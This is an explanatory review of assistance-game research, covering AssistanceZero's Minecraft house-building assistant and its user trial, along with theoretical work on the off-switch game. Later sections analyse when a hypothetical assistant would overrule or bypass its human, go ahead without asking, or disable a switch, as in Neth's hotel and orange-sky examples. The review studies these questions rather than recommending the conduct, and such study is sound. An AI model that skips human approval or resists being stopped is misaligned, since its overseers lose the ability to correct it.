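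AssistanceZero fills the two gaps with learned predictions. Its recurrent network takes in the history h of the game so far and has four outputs, or "heads":

- the policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- the value head estimates the total discounted reward from this point on;
- the goal head gives, for each location, the probability of each block type in the finished house;
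- the human-action head gives the probability of each action the human might take next.

The goal head produces ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 in all, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. These are enough to calculate an action's expected reward, because changing a block affects the edit distance only at that location. But they don't directly express how blocks go together. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all brick, the head can only give each material a 50% chance at every location. Once the human places one stone block, the network makes a new prediction from the longer history and can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

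Before each move, the search runs a fixed number of simulations, 100 during training. Each simulation starts from the current history and has three stages.

1. Selection. The search chooses the assistant action with the highest value of

   Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)).

Here Q is the action's average result so far, π is its probability from the policy head, N(h) is the number of choices made at this point in earlier simulations, N(h, a) is how many of those choices were this action, and c is a constant, set to 1. The search then draws a human action from the human-action head, works out the new grid, and estimates the reward from the goal head. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not visited.
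2. Expansion. The network computes its four outputs for the new history.
3. Backup. The search adds the estimated rewards along the path to the value estimate at its end, with later rewards discounted. It then updates the average result of every action on the path.

The second part of the selection formula keeps the search from settling on an action too early. Suppose the search has made 16 choices at a given point. Placing a wall block has averaged 0.6 over nine tries, and digging has averaged 0.5 over three. If the policy head gives each a probability of 0.3, their scores are 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72 and 0.5 + 0.30 = 0.80, so the search tries digging next. After all the simulations, the assistant picks an action at random, favouring those the search chose most often.

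The search also accounts for what the assistant might learn by watching. Suppose the goal head gives a 40% chance that a certain location should be stone, so placing stone there has an expected reward of −0.2. In some simulations the human places stone beside it, and the goal head uses this longer history to raise the chance to 90%. Placing the block is then worth +0.8. Waiting for evidence can therefore score better than guessing, even without an instruction to be cautious.

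Laidlaw and colleagues added two refinements to the search. A hundred simulations cannot cover thousands of actions, so the search first chooses a type of action, such as placing or breaking, and then a location and a block. To reduce noise in the reward estimates, it also calculates the reward for the assistant's action using the goal prediction from before the human's simulated move, and the reward for the human's action using the prediction from after it. Only the human's move gives new evidence about the goal.

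Earlier methods had used parts of this approach. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of the game, but it assumes that the player can see everything and that each move has only one possible result. POMCP, a search method for POMDPs, handles hidden information but must be given the model that AssistanceZero learns.

### Training the four heads

Each head learns from recorded play. For a stretch of n timesteps, the network minimises the loss

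L = (1/n) Σₜ [ λ₁ · KL(π_search ‖ π(· | hₜ)) + λ₂ · (V(hₜ) − Gₜ)² − λ₃ · log p(θ | hₜ) + λ₄ · KL(p(θ | hₜ) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ₅ · log p(a_H | hₜ) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Gₜ is the discounted reward that the pair later received, and p_old is the goal prediction that the network made when it first recorded the timestep. λ₁ to λ₅ are the weights of the terms.

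| Term | What it trains the network to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | choose actions as the search did | 1 |
| Second | predict the reward still to come | 0.01 |
| Third | predict the finished house | 3 |
| Fourth | stay close to its earlier predictions of the house | rises from 0 to 30 |
| Fifth | predict the human's next action | 1 |

The third and fifth terms use information that the assistant will not have when it plays. The simulator sampled the house, so it can supply the right answer for every location during training. Training therefore needs a collection of realistic goals and a human model, but nobody has to rate the assistant's behaviour.

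The logarithm in the third term penalises confident mistakes heavily. A probability of 0.9 for the correct block gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. A network minimises this loss on average by outputting the true probabilities given its observations. This partly answers the doubt that deep learning would produce assistants that keep track of their own uncertainty, since the network here learns to output its uncertainty about the goal. Those probabilities are correct only for houses and human behaviour like those in training, and there is no guarantee that the network's estimates will be close to them.

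The fourth term counters the goal head's tendency to overfit to the houses it has seen most recently. This overfitting probably happens because each round of training collects only 64 timesteps from each of 256 parallel games, so a full episode takes about 23 rounds and the same few hundred houses appear in round after round. The term pulls new predictions towards older ones, which makes the network slower to forget other houses.

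The whole training loop repeats three steps:

1. Play 64 timesteps in each of the 256 games, with the search choosing the assistant's actions and the human model choosing the human's.
2. Store the results in a buffer that holds the last 262,144 timesteps.
3. Draw 65,536 timesteps from the buffer, update the network to reduce the loss, and use the new network for the next round of play.

As in AlphaZero, the policy head learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from the improved policy head. After 500 rounds, the assistant has played about 8.2 million timesteps.

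### Results with a simulated human

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant over 1,000 episodes on houses not in the training set, with the same imitation-based human model they had used for training. "Human actions" counts only placing and breaking blocks. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
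| None (human model alone) | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … paid only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … with an extra loss for wrong block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | **79.8%** | **158** | **27.0%** |
| AssistanceZero without search in the test | **80.2%** | **158** | **27.3%** |

The margins of error are about one percentage point for the share of the house completed and three for the number of human actions, so AssistanceZero's lead is far too large to be due to chance. No single column is enough to show that the assistant helped, because an assistant that obstructed the human would also reduce the number of human actions and increase its own share of the work. But with AssistanceZero, the pair also finished more of the house. The human model contributed about 53 percentage points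 instead of 71, and the assistant contributed 27, so roughly two thirds of the assistant's work replaced work the human would have done, and one third was additional.

The results for PPO are less reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues also list 21 PPO variants, and in that list, what appears to be the assistant from the table's fourth row built nothing. Some variants did harm. The worst assistant scored −14.4% for its own building, and the pair completed only 62.4% of the house. Another variant tests the explanation for PPO's failure. When the researchers gave the best PPO assistant a goal-prediction head and trained it in the same way as AssistanceZero's, the assistant's share of the house fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Learning to predict the house was apparently not enough without a search that used the predictions to choose actions.

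Two ablations, which are tests with one component removed, gave less precise results, with margins of error of around five points. Without memory, AssistanceZero built −0.6% of the house, compared with 25.2% for the full version in the same test. The grid already shows which player last changed each location, but the network evidently needs more history than that. Without the term that keeps goal predictions close to earlier ones, the assistant built 18.1%, a smaller drop that is less certain given the margins of error.

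Removing the search during testing did not reduce performance, so AssistanceZero did not beat PPO only because it had more computing time for each move. By the end of training, the policy head had learned whatever the search could contribute, so an assistant can run quickly without planning ahead or consulting its goal predictions. When they included the search, Laidlaw and colleagues used 20 simulations per move, about as many as one consumer graphics card can run in real time.

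However, the PPO assistants trained for only about 4.9 million timesteps, compared with 8.2 million for AssistanceZero, which also ran 100 simulations per timestep. More training might have helped PPO a little, although a policy that has stopped building has little to learn from.

### What counts as solving the game

The older intractability results concern finding an optimal solution in the worst case, so AssistanceZero does not contradict them. It finds a good approximate best response to one human model, in a game with a helpful structure. The reward splits into separate amounts for each location, the simulator can calculate it exactly from the plan, and both players see the whole grid. Nobody can compute the best possible score in a game of this size, so it is unknown how far 79.8% falls short of it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi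 and colleagues, 2026) calls the algorithm "empirically performant" but treats provably optimal play as an open problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still says that solving assistance games is largely considered intractable.

MBAG also leaves out the decision that the off-switch game was about. The assistant never asks for approval, and the human can't switch it off, only undo its work afterwards. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' videos, the assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps to remove the rest. It responds to the correction because breaking a block is evidence about the plan, and the goal head can apply that evidence to the whole wall. The Berkeley group had hoped uncertainty would produce this behaviour. But a misplaced block loses one point and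 takes one action to remove, so there is little reason to ask first, and good behaviour here is weak evidence about settings where mistakes are permanent.

It is also unusually easy to check the assistant's work in MBAG, because the player sees the plan as a transparent blueprint over the world and can spot a wrong block at a glance. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, object that research on assistance has concentrated on what the user wants and neglected whether she can evaluate the help. A programmer may reject a sweeping change to her code because it would take too long to inspect, even if it is an improvement. In their model, the assistant proposes a change and the user accepts it with probability

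σ(κ[ΔV − ρ · g(d)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here ΔV is the improvement as she values it, d is how far the proposal is from what she has now, and g converts that distance into the effort of checking the proposal. ρ is how much this effort deters her, and a high κ means she responds more decisively. A refusal is therefore ambiguous, since she may dislike the proposal or find it too hard to check.

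Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, she will probably reject the proposal that reveals most about ρ. In their example, the improvement equals the distance, the effort is the distance squared, ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. She is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2, but the most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where she accepts only about one time in six. An assistant that only seeks approval will miss such proposals. A planner that looks two proposals ahead did better than simpler methods when the effort of checking was the main obstacle, but Zhu and colleagues tested it only with simulated users on small graphs.

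## Human models and the trial with real users, 2025

AssistanceZero learns entirely from a simulated user, called the human model. The assistant learns to interpret a player's actions only from this model, so it can be only as good as the model is. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models in simulation, chose one, and tested the resulting assistant with sixteen people.

A mistake in the human model does harm even if the algorithm works perfectly. In the earlier example of two possible houses, one had stone where the other had a window, and seeing the player place stone there raised the probability of the first house from 50% to 91%. But if real players often fill in a whole wall and cut the windows out later, they would be equally likely to place stone there for either house, and the probability should stay at 50%. The assistant would expect to gain 0.82 for each block it placed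 for the first house where the two designs differ. On average, it would actually gain nothing, and the player would have to undo half of its work.

### Eight models of a player

Two of the eight models maximise reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one with PPO, adding a bonus for randomness that makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational, and the other with AlphaZero. Both could see the plan and learned by building houses on their own, without human data.

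Another three models imitate people. The researchers recorded 18 episodes in which five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before, built houses from the training set. In nine episodes the person built alone, and in the other nine an experienced player who could not see the plan helped. The researchers then used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a person's next action. They trained one model on the solo episodes, one on the assisted episodes, and one on all 18.

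Eighteen episodes is very little data for a neural network. To get more training examples from them, the researchers swapped block types at random, so a recording of someone building in stone could also serve as an example of building in wood. They also gave the imitators a memory of earlier moves. The formal definition lets the human's action depend only on the current grid and the plan, but the imitators predicted people less well without the memory. A model with a memory can also represent players of different skill, because a player's early moves partly indicate how good she is.

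The last three models use piKL, a method from Jacob, Wu and colleagues' *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). Each model combines one of the three imitators with the same kind of tree search that AssistanceZero uses, but run from the position of the player, who can see the plan. The search looks for actions that bring the house closer to completion, while the imitator's predictions steer it towards what a person would probably do.

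The table gives each model's prediction error and how much of a house it builds alone. The error is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action a person took. A lower error is better. With natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%.

| Human model | Error, people alone | Error, people with an assistant | Built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
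|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all episodes | **1.89** | **1.99** | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
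| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models build far too fast, finishing about 80% of the house in the time a person takes to finish a quarter. They also predict people's actions poorly. Giving equal probability to each of the game's roughly 20,000 actions, including the impossible ones, would produce an error of about 10. The PPO model's error was higher than that, so it must often have given almost no probability to the actions people took.

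Much of the theory of off-switch and assistance games assumes a Boltzmann-rational human, which the PPO model approximates. The model's failure casts doubt on that assumption but does not fairly test every version of it, because Laidlaw and colleagues list only one setting for the model's randomness. A noisier model would have made fewer confident mistakes, though it probably still would not have built things in the order people do.

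The imitators, by contrast, predict single actions best but finish only about 40% of a house in ten minutes, half as much as people. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. One slightly odd action leads to a grid unlike any in the recordings, which makes the next prediction worse, and the model drifts further from how a person would play.

### Why they chose piKL

The search in piKL counteracts this drift because it identifies actions that bring the house closer to the plan. The version based on all 18 episodes builds at close to human speed, and its error on solo play is only 0.09 higher than the imitator's.

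The match in speed is partly due to tuning. The search constant c determines how closely piKL follows the imitator. In three minutes, the model finished 39% of the house at c = 10, 26% at c = 30 and 21% at c = 50, while people finished 25%. The researchers chose 30 because it gave both a fairly low error and a realistic speed, so the match does not show that piKL would fit a new group of players equally well.

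The piKL models also predict people less well when an assistant is present, which is the case that matters for training an assistant. Adding the search to the combined imitator raises the error by 0.09 for people building alone and by 0.21 for people with an assistant, and the other two piKL models show the same pattern. This is probably because the search assumes the other player will do nothing. A person who sees the assistant working on the roof may start on the door instead. The search doesn't account for this, although the imitator may have learned some of it from the assisted episodes.

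A person may also choose her actions according to what she thinks the assistant has understood. If it has already begun to copy her stone wall, she doesn't need to show it the material again. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the assistant's beliefs out of their formal human model, citing the 2016 CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that the human's optimal strategy in general depends on the assistant's beliefs as well. They are right about the general case, because in the 2016 reduction to a POMDP, the rule that assigns human actions to goals can change at every step as the assistant's beliefs change. The imitators' memory might capture some of the ways people adapt to what the assistant has understood, but only those that five people showed in nine assisted episodes.

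To see how much the choice matters, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and paired every assistant with every model for 100 episodes. The simulated player based on piKL and all 18 episodes took 250 actions to build alone. It took:

- 230 with the assistant trained on the PPO model;
- 204 with the assistant trained on the combined imitator;
- 183 with the assistant trained on the same piKL model.

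It completed 91% to 93% of the house in every case. The last assistant had the advantage of being tested with the player it had trained with. But it also did well with the combined imitator as the player, reducing that player's actions from 200 to 159, the fewest with any of the eight assistants. The assistants trained on imitators were close behind, at 163 to 166, and differences this small could be due to chance.

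An assistant trained on one kind of player can be worse than no help for another. The PPO player took 389 actions alone and 537 with the assistant trained on the solo imitator.

These tests paired assistants only with simulated players. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained on the combined piKL model for the rest of their experiments, and real people tried only that one of the eight. The evidence that a more realistic human model produces a more helpful assistant therefore comes only from simulation. A designer could instead keep retraining the assistant on data from the people who use it. BlockAssist, Gensyn's open-source demonstration, does this after each episode, but the company's announcement includes no results.

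### Comparison with assistants that imitate

To compare assistance games with the way developers train current AI assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues also built Minecraft versions of two stages of that training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict text that people have written. In the Minecraft equivalent, the combined imitator built houses in 10,000 simulated episodes. The researchers removed the plan from the records of these episodes and trained a network to predict the builder's next action without it. As an assistant, this network works rather like code autocompletion. It builds when it predicts the player's next action with high confidence, and otherwise does little.

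The second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a language model learns to imitate good answers written by people. Here the pretrained network learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the nine assisted episodes. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the one whose assistant built the most.

They tested each assistant with the combined piKL model as the player.

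| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned (SFT) | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | **92.6%** | **179** | **26.0%** |

AssistanceZero reduced the player's actions by 27%. The fine-tuned assistant reduced them by less than 2%, which is within the margin of error. AssistanceZero's margin is wider, at 11 actions rather than 4, but the two assistants differ by more than 60 actions.

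Unlike the other two assistants, AssistanceZero had trained with the simulated player used in this test, but this explains only a small part of the gap. In the smaller test of all eight assistants, the one trained with the combined imitator reduced the piKL player's actions by 18%, even though it had never trained with that player either.

The assistants also had unequal amounts of practice. They all ultimately depend on the same 18 recordings of people, but AssistanceZero could learn from millions of timesteps of play with a simulated user, while the fine-tuned assistant had nine examples of one person helping. Imitating so few examples is likely to cause the same compounding errors that slowed down the imitation-based human models. The comparison is therefore good evidence that practice with a simulated user beats imitation when recordings are scarce. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning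 in language models, which have far more examples to learn from.

### The trial with sixteen people

In the trial, sixteen participants each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human Minecraft player. The houses came from the test set, which none of the assistants had seen, and each participant had a different one.

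The trial used a within-subject design, in which each participant served as her own comparison. People differ greatly in Minecraft skill, so comparing separate groups would have been unreliable with only sixteen participants. But people also get faster when they build the same house repeatedly. Each participant therefore built it once for practice, and the researchers then varied the order of the four conditions using a Latin square, which puts each condition in each position equally often. Participants did not know what kind of assistant they had or whether the three assistants were different.

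After each round, participants rated the assistant's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned (SFT) | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero closed about 60% of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues call it "nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant" in one place, but elsewhere they say it leaves a "sizeable gap", which fits the ratings better.

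Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The researchers divided each person's count by that person's count when building alone, so that slow and fast players would have equal weight. They show the size of the reduction only in a chart. The test was one-sided, with p below 0.05, so this result is less secure than the difference in ratings between the two AI assistants. The main doubt about training on a human model was whether the benefit would carry over from the simulated player to real ones, and this result suggests that it did.

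In their comments, participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, but they found the fine-tuned assistant no help at all. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would break others that were wrong for the same reason, as in the video of the wall that was one block too high. It could also infer what to do from actions that were not corrections. When one player dug the outline of a foundation, AssistanceZero began to dig out the inside, and when a player started a roof, it continued the roof while she worked elsewhere.

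Nobody programmed these responses, but the assistant could learn them from corrections during training, because a simulated player whose search has access to the plan earns a point for each of the assistant's mistakes it removes. The comments and videos show that the assistant also responded to corrections from real people, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how often it understood a correction or drew the wrong conclusion from one.

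### The missing RLHF baseline

Assistance games are supposed to be an alternative to RLHF, yet neither the simulations nor the trial included an assistant trained with RLHF. In a summary for general readers, Laidlaw and colleagues say the comparison assistant was developed with "similar techniques to ChatGPT and other AI chatbots", but it had gone through only the stages that come before RLHF. They give three reasons for leaving RLHF out.

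One reason the paper gives for not training an RLHF assistant is that RLHF usually involves a single agent, so the human player in the building game makes the standard techniques hard to apply. This is not very convincing, because fixing the human model had already turned the game into a single-agent problem for the paper's own algorithm. An RLHF assistant could have been trained in the same way.

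They also argue that people would struggle to judge the assistant's actions. RLHF for language models usually compares conversations that differ only in the last reply. The equivalent here would be to compare single actions, but more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and people can't tell whether a step left is better than a step up. Raters could avoid this problem by comparing longer stretches of play. Lang and colleagues already assume in their analysis of RLHF that people compare whole runs, and Laidlaw and colleagues themselves cite Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (2024), which extends the method beyond single replies. Comparing long stretches would have been a lot of work, since an episode can last 1,500 timesteps, but the piKL player's plan was available in the simulator and could have supplied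 artificial ratings.

Their last reason is that, for language models, SFT alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF when fine-tuning already produces a capable assistant. But in the building game, the fine-tuned assistant built 3% of the house, so further training had much room to improve it.

The PPO results are a better reason to expect little from RLHF in this game. Developers often use PPO for the last step of RLHF, and here PPO barely learned to help even when it received the exact reward, which a reward model fitted to people's judgements could at best approximate. Still, those PPO assistants were trained from scratch. One that began with the fine-tuned network would have been able to place some correct blocks from the start, and it might have kept building long enough to learn. AssistanceZero beat imitation and PPO in this game, but without that experiment it is unclear whether it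 would also beat RLHF.

Comparison with an RLHF baseline would still have revealed little about deception, the main reason Laidlaw and colleagues give for wanting to replace RLHF. Lang and colleagues' examples of deception depend on raters who see only part of what happened, but in the building game only the plan is hidden, so an assistant cannot conceal a mistake.

### What the participants could not test

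The participants' goals were also unusually simple. The researchers gave each person a blueprint of a house to build, so the goal was explicit and never changed. Someone designing her own house might change her mind halfway through, or enjoy building the roof and not want help with it. The assistant's score counts only correct blocks, so it doesn't measure that enjoyment. The assistant had also trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, and it might do much worse with someone who wanted to build a ship.

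The trial measured helpfulness but could not measure deference, because the game has no off switch. An assistant could earn the same ratings and save the same number of actions whether or not it would have accepted being stopped. To test deference, researchers would have to add a switch that the player can use and the assistant can disable, along with mistakes that take more than one block to repair.

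## Imperfect humans, incomplete preferences and several agents, 2025 to 2026

No trial has tested deference, so the argument for it still depends on the 2017 off-switch theorem and its assumptions. Garber and colleagues had already dropped the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers asked what happens if the assistant doesn't value information or can't trust the human's answer, if the human can't rank her options, and if she has more than one assistant.

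### An assistant that does not value learning

The usual explanation of the theorem is that deferring is a way of learning what the human wants, and that free information never makes a decision worse. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. Suppose an agent can find out which of several facts E is true before it picks an action f. Then

Σ p(E) · max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f],

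where the sum runs over the possible facts and each maximum over the possible actions. The left side is the average value of choosing after learning, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Sven Neth (2025) illustrates this with an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, she approves 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

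Neth's paper, in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, gives two reasons why an assistant like Rob might not ask. One is that it might not value learning:

1. Uncertainty about Alice's preferences gives Rob a reason to defer only if Rob values learning about them.
2. Good's theorem guarantees that Rob values learning only if learning is free, Rob maximises expected utility, and Rob is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
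3. Real assistants may not meet these conditions.
4. So uncertainty about Alice's preferences does not guarantee that Rob will defer.

Neth's argument deals mostly with the third step. Many people give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and they might want assistants that do the same. Such an assistant may refuse free information because the evidence could mislead it. An assistant that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also refuse. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it. An advanced assistant would also know that it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong. If it gives this any probability above zero, Neth argues, then in some situations it maximises expected utility by refusing to learn.

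These points weaken Good's theorem more than they weaken the original game's result. If Alice knows the value U of the action and never makes mistakes, waiting yields the larger of U and 0. For every possible U, this is at least as good as acting or switching off, so Rob loses nothing by waiting even if it considers only the worst case. If Alice's decision takes effect automatically, Rob also doesn't need to update its beliefs correctly. Neth accepts in a footnote that much depends on whether Alice's decision takes effect automatically or Rob hears it and then chooses for itself. The argument about learning applies mainly when Rob chooses, for example if it has to interpret an ambiguous email from Alice before deciding what to do.

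### An answer that may be wrong

Neth's other argument grants all of Good's assumptions, but Rob is no longer certain that Alice's answer reflects what she wants:

1. The theorem assumes that Alice approves exactly those actions that are good for her, and that Rob knows this.
2. Real answers can mislead. Rob may mishear her, or she may lie, deceive herself or answer strategically.
3. An assistant with an accurate picture of people will therefore give some probability ε to a misleading answer.
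4. If Rob is confident enough in its plan, even a small ε makes asking worse than acting.
5. So Rob may not defer, even though it values information.

For the fourth step, suppose Rob now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40, and asking an Alice who never misleads is worth 40.5. If her answer is the wrong way round with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

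which is below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Rob's confidence makes a big difference here. In the earlier version, where the hotel was worth between −40 and 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, and Rob would keep asking until her answers were wrong 31% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that an assistant may bypass a human who makes mistakes. Their human rarely made serious ones, however, while Neth's Alice is as likely to turn down a hotel worth 90 as one worth 1. If Alice's errors followed the 2017 pattern, she could be wrong nearly 8% of the time before Rob did better by booking without asking. The 1.2% figure is therefore too pessimistic if most errors occur in close decisions, but there is no reason to expect that of lies and misunderstandings.

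The example also shows the difference between deferring to Alice and learning from her. At ε = 2%, asking her and obeying is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever she said. Even after a refusal, Rob would see a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel, and booking would be worth 2.8 on average.

Neth accepts that it is reasonable for Rob to overrule an answer that is probably mistaken, if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the off switch was meant to protect people when designers got human preferences wrong. Once answers can mislead, whether Rob defers depends on its initial probabilities over those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to get right. Neth borrows another example from Russell, in which the assistant has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky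 orange. If it is confident enough that people would accept this, it goes ahead without asking.

Designers could instead build Rob to assume that people never mislead it, but that assumption is false and would handicap Rob in tasks such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Neth presents this as a dilemma for "provably beneficial" AI, Russell's name for his goal. Strong assumptions make it possible to prove that an assistant will defer, but real assistants may not satisfy them, and little can be proved from weaker assumptions that cover more assistants. He responds to the objection that failures would be rare by arguing that a single one could be irreversible and that misleading answers are common. He does not estimate how often an assistant would fail to defer, and the two hotel examples suggest that the rate would vary enormously with the assistant's confidence. His arguments against a guarantee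 are convincing, but they leave open whether uncertainty makes deference more likely in practice.

### A game in which the human sends comparisons

In Neth's example, Rob starts with a belief about the hotel. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models where such a belief comes from. In a signalling game, a sender who knows something sends a message, and a receiver uses it to choose an action. Here the human is the sender and the assistant is the receiver. In one of the paper's examples, the human wants to make a good risotto, and the assistant is learning how much butter she likes.

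1. Chance determines how much she likes each possible recipe, and also the random errors she will make when comparing recipes.
2. She sends the assistant a list of comparisons, such as preferring 6.5 units of butter to 3.5.
3. The assistant uses the list to estimate her tastes. It then considers a new recipe and can adopt it, keep her present one, or leave the choice to her.
4. If the assistant defers, she picks the recipe that seems better to her, which may not be the one she would really enjoy more.

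Both players receive the value of the chosen recipe. The assistant's estimate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For any two recipes, it gives a best guess of the difference in value and a measure of how uncertain that guess is.

Let m be the assistant's best guess of how much better the new recipe is, v the variance of that guess, and q the variance of her error when she compares the two recipes. The formulas that Benavoli and colleagues derive for the three moves then simplify to a single expression for the gain from deferring over the next best move:

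Δ = (v/s) · φ(m/s) − |m| · Φ(−|m|/s), with s = √(v + q).

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. If the assistant is certain, v is zero, so the first term vanishes and only a loss remains. With m = 1 and q = 2, deferring loses 0.24 when v = 0 and gains 0.26 when v = 4.

| | Assistant certain of her tastes | Assistant uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes no errors | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
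| Human makes errors | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the assistant is uncertain enough |

When the human makes errors, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. This agrees with the 2017 paper, except that the uncertainty is now what remains after the assistant has learned from data, not something the designer sets by hand.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant received 30 comparisons containing errors. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of her tastes never deferred. Three assistants that tracked their uncertainty, using approximations of different quality, sometimes did, and their decisions were broadly similar. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that give only point predictions. They name neural networks as an example, though a neural network can also output probabilities, as AssistanceZero's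 does for each block of the house. Their model also assumes that both players know the correct starting distribution over her tastes, which they admit is unlikely in practice. It therefore doesn't cover the case Neth worries about, in which the assistant starts with the wrong distribution.

As in the other games with a shared payoff, the human has no reason to lie. The strategic answers that Neth describes would therefore have to come from someone who mistrusts the assistant or has another aim.

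Each message may also reduce the payoff, and deferring takes one more message than acting because the human has to answer. Any reduction, however small, stops an assistant that is certain of her tastes from asking, even if she never errs. With m = 1, v = 4 and no human error, an uncertain assistant would ask as long as the message reduced the payoff by less than about 0.40. Benavoli and colleagues advise a human who values the off switch not to penalise messages. This is sensible if a designer chose the penalty. Often, though, the penalty reflects the human's own time, and an assistant that ignored this would serve her badly.

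The 2017 game takes the proposed action as given. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which the same three researchers released in December 2025, also covers how the assistant chooses what to propose. It could choose the proposal with the largest expected improvement, or the one the human is most likely to approve. The researchers call the approval-seeking rule "corporate". If the assistant knows her tastes and she makes no errors, any improvement, however small, satisfies this rule, so reaching the best option can take many rounds. They point out that most companies now sell language models on some form of pay-per-use plan and so profit from frequent exchanges.

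### Options that the human cannot rank

So far, the human could always say which of two options she preferred, even if she was sometimes wrong. Benavoli and colleagues consider two reasons she might be unable to.

She may not notice small differences. In this version of the game, she reports a preference only if one recipe is better than the other by more than a minimum amount, and otherwise says she can't tell them apart. When she can't, the payoff of deferring is a pair of values, one for each recipe, both reduced by a small penalty for her indecision. If the assistant is certain of her tastes and knows the difference is too small for her to notice, it does better not to ask. As before, the assistant needs some uncertainty to have a reason to defer.

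She may also want several things that she can't measure on one scale. In the later paper's main example, an employee of an online shop has to decide whether to refund a customer at once, and the outcomes include the money involved and whether the refund fits the shop's returns policy. If refunding at once scores 3 points better than the alternative on one of these and 2 points worse on the other, neither option is better overall unless she has some way to weigh the money against the policy.

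If the assistant insists on an answer, she might weigh the two considerations slightly differently each time. Suppose the weight on the first, w, is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on the second. She chooses the refund when 3w is greater than 2(1 − w), or when w is above 0.4, which happens 75% of the time. Someone who sees only her answers would think that she prefers the refund and makes a mistake one time in four, although she has made no mistakes. If an option were better on both counts, she would choose it every time.

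Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this, with weights that vary only slightly around an intended value. A rational person who has to choose between options she can't compare looks like an error-prone person with a single scale of value. An assistant that ignores its own uncertainty will then never defer to her. RLHF usually forces people to make such choices, so the researchers call current alignment procedures "flawed from the start". Their theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because an assistant that is uncertain enough would still defer, even though the forced answers add apparent errors.

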